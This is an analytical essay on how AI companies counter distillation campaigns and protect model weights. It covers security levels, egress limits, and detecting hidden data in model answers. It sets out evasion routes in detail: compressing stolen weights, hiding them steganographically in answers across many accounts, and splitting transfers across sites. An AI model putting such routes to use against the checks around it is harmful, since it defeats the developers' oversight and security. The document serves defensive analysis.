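Evading detection can still make distillation harder. A distiller who leaves each account idle for 16 hours a day to look human needs three times as many accounts to collect answers at the same rate. Strict identity checks are also more useful for the account types that distillers exploit most. Anthropic tightened them for education, security research and start-up programmes, although real students and founders have to pass the same checks.

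Altering the answers is the most contentious measure. The CIA did something similar when it fed faulty technology to Soviet collectors, but altering answers can be much milder. A provider can shorten the reasoning, reach the right answer by another route or vary the style. It can also move a suspected account to a weaker model without telling the user.

The mildest changes to a model's answers would hardly hurt honest customers, but a student model can still learn from a correct answer in an odd style. Stronger changes would do more damage to the student model, but also to the work of any honest customer who received them. Suppose a provider has 5 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 24,900 honest ones. If the provider secretly weakened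 its answers to those accounts, an honest customer could end up with a mistake in a legal document or a hospital's software, and would have no reason to check the answer more carefully than usual.

A distiller, by contrast, expects such tricks. The agencies say the Chinese companies already have sophisticated systems for evaluating answers and detecting countermeasures. If the full model gets 90 per cent of a set of hard questions right and the weaker substitute gets 80 per cent, a test of 200 questions will usually tell them apart, because the full model should get about 180 right, give or take four, and the substitute about 160, give or take six. Two hundred questions is a lot for one account but very little for a campaign that asks millions. The distiller can also run any code it receives and throw away what fails.

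Very small changes would be harder to detect but would do less damage. Altered answers may be most useful for wasting the time of distillers, who would then have to check material they would otherwise have trusted.

The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's answers, since a secretly weakened model could make a safety test worthless. This works for testers the provider knows, but an independent researcher with an ordinary account would get no warning. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that legitimate heavy users may also now wonder whether they are getting the model they paid for. Asking suspected distillers to verify their identity would be fairer than secretly weakening their answers, even though it warns them. A provider could then reserve altered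 answers for accounts that a human analyst has confirmed as fraudulent.

Sharing information between companies is easier to justify. If a campaign splits its requests evenly among four providers, each sees only a quarter of them, and an account network banned by one can continue at the other three. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. SecureWorld notes that the advisory does not specify who should organise wider sharing or what legal protection participants would have, a problem Banerjee and Aarne had also raised. Companies could limit the harm to customers by treating another provider's warning as a reason to investigate an account rather than close it. They could also share addresses, payment identifiers and timing, but not customers' prompts.

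Each of these measures makes the product slightly less convenient. Toner (2026), testifying to the Senate about criminal uses of AI, said companies had had "mixed success" in detecting misuse and had to balance prevention against easy access. Providers face the same tradeoff with distillation, since the features that make an API useful to a large business also make the model easier to copy.

### Did banning accounts slow the campaigns?

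Bans have not stopped distillation. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were banning suspected distillers in early 2025. OpenAI was still complaining about DeepSeek a year later. Anthropic says that when it bans one account in a proxy network, another replaces it.

The advisory suggests that Anthropic's measures of February 2026 did not stop it either. The agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that June, to train its Kimi K3 model. They also say that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

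It is unclear whether bans slowed the campaigns, because no provider has published monthly figures from before and after a round of bans. Such figures would still be hard to interpret, since detected traffic could fall because distillers gave up, moved to another provider or learned to hide better. FireEye's count of Chinese intrusions had the same weakness.

Bans can still make copying more expensive. If a false account costs $20 to set up and is used for 670 exchanges, a campaign of 16 million exchanges needs about 24,000 accounts, costing about $480,000. If the provider bans each account after 67 exchanges, the campaign needs about 240,000 accounts, costing $4.8 million. That might discourage a small company, though perhaps not Alibaba. The provider would also have to judge each account on a tenth of the evidence, so it would probably ban more legitimate new users by mistake.

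### Theft, espionage or common practice

American officials have increasingly described distillation as theft. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns. He argued that the campaigns let these entities release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Mahmood (2026) testified to the House committee on China that month that distillation was one of several ways to steal American AI capabilities. The State Department also sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar (2026).

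China's embassy in Washington called the White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In private talks, Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. They are right that it is standard, since AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Some American companies have also used a competitor's model to train their own. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had done this with OpenAI's output, according to Engadget.

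The Americans object to narrower conduct. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' answers to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic does not allow such use of its own models' answers without permission. A company that breaks terms it agreed to has at least breached a contract. Using false accounts to get past a regional ban adds deception, which is harder to excuse as common practice.

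It is less certain that this amounts to stealing a trade secret. The provider sells its answers to millions of people, so a single answer is hardly secret. A court might find it easier to protect reasoning that the provider deliberately hides. American trade-secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, which could cover false accounts. But it allows reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. A further difficulty for AI companies is that writers and publishers are suing several of them for training on copyrighted work without permission. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where illicit copying ends and normal industry practice begins.

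Distillation counts as espionage only if a state is trying to obtain the secrets. The agencies say only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which SecureWorld notes is an inference offered without direct evidence of state direction. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but contain no instruction to distil American models. According to one person familiar with the discussions, Chinese developers recently asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, which they would have had little reason to do if the state were running the campaigns.

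On the published evidence, these are commercial campaigns that the Chinese state probably knows about and benefits from. Secret evidence may show more state involvement, although, as in Ding's case, a link to the state could be hard to prove in court. Whether the state directs the campaigns affects how a government should respond, because sanctions on one company will not stop an intelligence service that can use another.

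### Threats of sanctions and talks with Beijing

The American government has been slower to punish the companies than to accuse them. In July 2026, Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu that some distillation could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitment, according to the Reuters review. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert campaigns that amounted to theft.

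American companies need a licence, which they are unlikely to get, to send goods, software or technology to anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reports that a government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025, but that officials held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Besides distillation, American officials had accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and trying to obtain restricted chips.

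Listing a company would not directly stop it from distilling, because the providers already refuse to serve it and it reaches their models through resellers. Listing would have more effect by making it harder for the company to get the chips needed to train a student model. On 16 November, the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation the next day, the department referred Reuters to earlier statements, including Bessent's from July.

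Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and spoke warmly of each other. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they still disagreed over AI chips and export controls, and that they were expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, which gives Washington a reason to avoid new sanctions before then.

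## Model weights: security levels, egress limits and detecting a copy in progress

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model in one transfer, whereas distillation gives a rival only some of its skills. No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading AI company's model, though a successful theft could have stayed secret.

RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models. Both of these leaks apparently came through people outside the company that developed the model.

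### Thirty-eight routes and five levels

RAND's 2024 report is the usual starting point for protecting weights. RAND interviewed about 30 experts, studied past attacks and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These include running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, tampering with suppliers, reading the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, breaking into buildings and bribing staff. RAND judged eight of the 38 out of reach for criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for states. A strong defence against one route may do nothing about another. For instance, encrypting the main copy of a model does not protect a second copy that an engineer has left on a test server.

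RAND then set out what a company would need at each of its five security levels. Each level includes the measures below it:

| Level | Main additions | Independent layers of defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Software updates, two-step login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted when they move, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, decoys | 2 |
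| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that protect the weights while in use | 4 |
| SL5 | Storage on a completely separate network, very few trusted suppliers, protection equal to that of top-secret intelligence | 8 |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. In 2024 RAND said SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

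The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered these limits extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would severely disrupt legitimate work without stopping theft.

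### What the companies claim

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections that it called AI Safety Level 3. The company described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for sensitive access and early limits on outgoing data. It said these controls should protect against most attackers, including criminal groups. Its policy excluded from that scope sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company specifically, for example with a new kind of attack or a recruited employee.

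The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's levels. They recommend roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyber-attacks and roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The framework warns that one company's precautions are worth much less if its competitors do not match them. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to block outgoing connections unless someone had explicitly approved them.

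These are mostly the companies' own descriptions, and none is an independent audit. In AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues made an informed guess that their fictional leading company would be at about SL2 in early 2026. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at Anthropic, present the method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* as a way to move from SL3 to SL4, which points to a similar range. Leading companies are therefore probably around SL2 or SL3, which would leave them exposed to a state that made them a priority.

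Outsiders also lack an agreed test of whether a company's model weights are safe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do not define model weights as critical data, and that the networks linking AI chips have no points where a defender could inspect the traffic. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), that compares AI data centres with older supercomputing centres and looks for gaps in their security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft carries out the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres. But the draft offers only basic recommendations, so a company could not yet use it to prove that its weights were safe.

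### Weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues published the most detailed plan for SL5, a draft standard, in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes AI companies, chip providers and data-centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but their companies do not necessarily endorse the draft.

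The draft puts the company's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights are kept on that network in "weight enclaves", each within a single building. Any program that needs the weights themselves, such as one that trains or runs the model, must run inside an enclave, and the company must test and sign it first. Researchers can send requests from the rest of the network and receive answers, but they cannot open the weights.

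A hardware device at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave per second. Because the limit is physical, a hacker who has taken over the enclave's software cannot raise it. The company also monitors outgoing traffic for unusual volumes and hidden data. Under the draft, each company sets its own limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

An egress limit works only if the weights are much larger than the material that legitimately has to leave. A company can send out less by keeping data-heavy work inside the enclave and releasing only the results, such as a model's answer without its written reasoning.

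### How long a copy takes

The time needed to copy a model over a network is

transfer time = size ÷ permitted rate.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Sending that much data out of a network takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second.

The extra time is useful only if somebody is likely to notice. If the defender has a probability p of detecting the theft on any given day, the chance of detecting it within T days is

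1 − (1 − p)^T.

If a company had a 5 per cent chance of detecting a transfer each day, it would have a 99 per cent chance of catching one that took 93 days. That would fall to about 9 per cent if the daily chance were 0.1 per cent.

The limit also gives the defender time to respond. Suppose an alarm goes off on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday evening. At 1 gigabit a second, the thief would have finished on Friday night, but at 1 megabit a second he would have only about 32 gigabytes by Monday evening, or 3 per cent of the model.

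### What compression does to the calculation

A thief can shrink the weights before sending them. Developers compress models too, usually by no more than four times, because the smaller model has to work well straight away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that this would allow compression of 16 to 100 times:

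| Permitted rate | 1 terabyte uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 58 days | 9 days |

With 16-fold compression, a company with a 5 per cent chance of detection each day would catch the 1-megabit transfer only about 26 per cent of the time. By Monday evening, the thief in the weekend example would have about half of the compressed file.

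The evidence is better for a factor of 16 than for 100. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters and, after repair training, it scored 54.9 per cent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. The sizes they give imply a factor nearer 14 than 16, a small difference. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent when they compressed it about 11 times, though they gave it far less repair training. For the highest factors, they measured how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, but did not test its answers. Their results suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, but the leading companies' models are larger still. A company should plan for a factor of 16 and leave a margin in case 100 proves possible.

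Compression gives the defender another chance to notice the theft, because the thief has to compress the weights on machines he has broken into. Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to be harder to compress, but this increased the computing needed for compression by only 3 to 10 per cent, which would barely slow the thief.

Using the timing condition, a company can work out how low its limit has to be:

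permitted rate < size ÷ (compression × time to detect and respond).

The median espionage intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 lasted 122 days. To prevent an intruder from copying out a terabyte of weights, compressed 16 times, in that period, the egress limit would have to be about 47 kilobits a second, or roughly 500 megabytes a day. That might be enough for researchers who mostly read text, but not for those who need large files. Mandiant's figure comes from ordinary company networks, and a defender watching a single exit should do better. If the company could count on detecting and stopping the theft within five days, a limit of 1.1 megabits a second would be low enough.

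### Models that serve the public

A company that sells access to its model has to send out far more data than a research laboratory does. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. A service limited to 1 megabit a second could therefore supply at most 360,000 users, or about 7,000 if each also received one image a day. A service with 100 million text users needs about 280 megabits a second, and at that rate a terabyte can be sent out in eight hours.

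This may explain part of the disagreement among RAND's experts. A strict limit is practical for a model that only the company's own researchers use, but it could shut down a popular public service. The SL5 draft avoids the problem by allowing no outside connections. Its main example is a company whose models are close to automating AI research, so the company may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it.

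A thief who has taken over the computers that answer customers could hide pieces of the weights in the answers and send them to accounts he controls. Hiding data inside innocent-looking material is called steganography. Brown and colleagues imagine a thief with 200,000 accounts who uses a tenth of each answer to steal a model of 3.6 terabytes. They assume that he compresses it 32 times and that the company has a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting him each day. Their assumptions give these results:

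| What each account receives per day | Time without compression | Time with compression | Thief's chance of success, without and with compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days | 0.2%, 83% |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89%, over 99% |
| The text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.4 hours | Over 99% in both cases |

In the text-only case, compression makes an almost hopeless theft likely to succeed. But that assumes 200,000 accounts, and the largest proxy network in Anthropic's report on distillation had more than 20,000 at once. With 20,000, the compressed text-only theft would take about five years. The assumption of a fixed daily risk also favours the thief, because a company is more likely to notice a theft that uses more accounts or sends more data.

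Images and speech are a greater danger than text because their files are so large. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on machines that send out only text, and producing images and speech on other machines. A thief who controlled the language model could then send data out only as text, which carries less of it.

### Running the answers again

Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to find data hidden in text. The company keeps a secure record of every request and answer. A computer that the thief does not control picks some requests at random, runs them through a trusted copy of the model, and checks whether the model would have given the recorded answers.

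A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it chooses each token partly at random. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so a checker that knows the seed can reproduce them and should get the same token. Small differences remain because computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In the experiments, these differences left more than one possible choice for only about 2 per cent of tokens.

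A thief has to hide his data in those few open choices. Suppose a model can choose among 131,072 tokens. Without a check, each token can carry up to 17 bits of stolen data, since 2^17 = 131,072. If the thief can choose freely only once in 50 tokens, and then only between two options, the average falls to

0.02 × 1 bit = 0.02 bits per token.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four freely available models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, they calculated that the check would cut a thief's capacity to less than 0.5 per cent of what it would otherwise be, making the theft at least 200 times slower.

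The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent for that result, while its introduction gives 0.01 per cent. If the rate applies to each token, the abstract's figure would mean up to five false alarms in an honest answer of 500 tokens, and the introduction's would mean about one in every 20 such answers. Either way, a company could not treat one odd token as proof of theft. It would have to look for an unusual number of odd tokens from one machine or in the answers to one group of accounts.

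Checking answers takes less computing time than producing them, because the checker can examine all the tokens in a finished answer at once, while the original model had to write them one after another. The checker also needs only a sample. If a company sends 500 million answers a day and 1 per cent contain stolen data, checking about 100,000 answers, or 0.02 per cent of the total, would find about 1,000 that contain stolen data.

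In the paper's main example, the check increases the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from one day to more than 200. Compressing the model by a factor of 16 would reduce that to about 12 days, and by a factor of 100 to two days. The 200-fold slowdown also assumes that, without the check, the thief could fill the answers with anything, including gibberish that a simple filter would catch. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief can hide at most about 5 bits per word in fluent text. If the thief would have to write fluent text even without the check, the check makes the theft roughly 40 times slower.

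The method works only if the thief has not taken over the checker or the records, and cannot predict which answers the checker will choose. It does not cover someone who carries out a disk or sends the weights by another route. Rinberg and colleagues have not shown how it performs on a model as large as the leading commercial ones, or against prompts chosen to leave as many tokens open as possible. But the check also finds faulty machines and software errors, which gives a company a reason to pay for it even if nobody tries to steal the weights.

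### Scrambling the weights on rented machines

AI companies often run their models on a cloud provider's computers, where they may control their own software but not the cables, the neighbouring machines or the people who can enter the building. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) addresses thieves who read the weights directly from an AI chip's memory or from the connection between the chip and its host computer. The thief might be another customer on the same network, someone controlling another chip in the same group, or a technician who attaches a device to the hardware.

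The thief sees raw numbers, with no labels showing which part of the model they belong to. Ordinary AI software makes these numbers easy to interpret because it stores the weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a regular order. CloakLM scatters the blocks and changes their order, while the company's own software keeps a map of their locations. CloakLM also limits the spare connection capacity that the thief could use to copy the data.

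Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Llama and Qwen models. They report that the models ran at close to normal speed and that the scrambling strongly resisted attempts to reconstruct them from copied memory or intercepted traffic. By comparison, they say confidential computing, in which the hardware shuts out even the machine's owner, adds a delay of about 10 to 20 per cent. They also say it controls who can read the chip's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted.

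CloakLM does not encrypt the weights either, and Jain and colleagues describe its purpose as "cost imposition, not secrecy". Anyone who can read the map can put the weights back in order, including a thief with full control of the operating system or of the software that divides the machine among customers, which the cloud provider normally runs. A state service might also have the time and computing power to work out the order without the map. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could partly undo a different scheme, which kept changing the weights mathematically. CloakLM may not share that weakness, but outside experts should try to break it before a company relies on it.

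### Copies the company does not control

A company that protects its own building perfectly can still lose its model through another organisation that runs a copy on its own computers. RAND includes this arrangement, "on-premises deployment", in its list of places that need protection. The Mistral leak began with that kind of customer. Limiting the data that leaves an enclave cannot protect a copy that is already outside it.

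Each additional copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. If a company keeps its weights at five sites, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing them each year, the chance of losing them somewhere is about 10 per cent. A thief who gets into more than one site can also steal the model faster. With ten enclaves, each limited to 1 megabit a second, he could take a different tenth from each and finish the 93-day transfer in about nine days. The company therefore has to set the transfer limit for all the copies together.

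A company can keep its most capable model in-house and give customers only older or smaller ones. If it has to share a leading model, it can ask the customer to follow the same security rules as its own sites. That will probably exclude many customers, and the company still has to trust an organisation whose staff it did not choose.

### Hard limits or better detection

Detection alone is a poor defence for something a thief needs to copy only once, because a company cannot recall a stolen model the way it can change a stolen password. Alarms also depend on people to respond, and those people may be asleep or worn down by false alarms. A physical limit on outbound data keeps working when the monitoring fails or is switched off by the thief.

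But strict limits have serious drawbacks, many of them for research. Companies increasingly want to train one model in several data centres at once, which means sending huge amounts of data between them. Under the SL5 draft, anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training impossible, and speculatively suggest delivering the training updates by disk once a day. A courier carrying one terabyte a day would average about 93 megabits a second, which is much faster than the strict limits in the table but far slower than the cables that data centres normally use.

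The disks then become a target, because a thief who bribes a courier or swaps a disk avoids the network limit, though he still needs the encryption key. The draft requires two people for critical operations on the weights and close vetting for anyone with unescorted access. It leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help. Every one of RAND's levels depends on trusting somebody, which is the same weakness that let Klaus Fuchs into Los Alamos.

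Some of the work will also take years. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep the weights encrypted until they are inside the chip and that run only approved code. Today's chips meet only some of these requirements, and a company has to persuade manufacturers to change their designs long before it can buy the new chips. Secure buildings also have to be planned far in advance. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, since the task is too large for one company's security budget.

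A state can steal from whichever company is easiest, so a company that accepts these burdens when a rival with a similar model does not may lose time without keeping the technology from anyone. This is a good argument for common rules, but a weaker excuse for the leading company to do nothing, because it has something the state cannot get elsewhere.

The choice is easier if the company makes it separately for each kind of model. For a leading model that only its own staff use, it should start with a strict egress limit, then try to improve detection enough to relax the limit. For a model that serves millions of customers, the limit must be loose, so the company depends more on checking answers, watching groups of accounts and keeping images and speech away from the weights. In both cases it can begin by finding and deleting unnecessary copies of the weights, which requires no new chips or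 buildings.

### After a theft

If the company interrupts the transfer, the thief may have little he can use. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. But the thief can keep the part he has copied and return for the rest, so the company has to find every route he used before it puts the same weights back into service. It might also replace that version with a newly trained one.

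Once the thief has a complete copy, a government can still restrict the sale of AI chips to him, and cloud companies can refuse to rent him any. These measures limit how widely he can use the model more than whether he can use it at all. At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, a billion tokens cost about $5,000, which an intelligence service could easily afford. He would need many more chips to serve millions of people or to train a better model from the stolen one.

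The company can try to prove where a copy came from by putting a slightly different hidden mark, called a watermark, in the weights at each site. Brown and colleagues took about a tenth of a second to add a mark that recorded the time and place, and they could still read it without errors after a short period of further training. They did not test whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it. Mistral said the version that leaked in 2024 had a watermark, but it had the leaked file to examine. An owner could not examine a stolen model that a state kept on its own secret computers.

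If a watermark or an informant identifies the source, the company can close that route, and the government can arrest or expel those responsible and sanction companies that use the model. An agency with the legal authority could try to delete the copy from the thief's servers, but it would have to find every backup, because a single offline copy would be enough to restore the model.

The company should also tell the people the model could harm. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the company can use its own copy to look for the same flaws and warn software makers about them before the thief exploits them. It cannot switch off the stolen copy or restore any safeguards the thief removes, so these warnings may do more good than trying to get the model back. They will work only if the company admits the theft quickly, which it may be reluctant to do while its lawyers and investors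 are still asking what happened.
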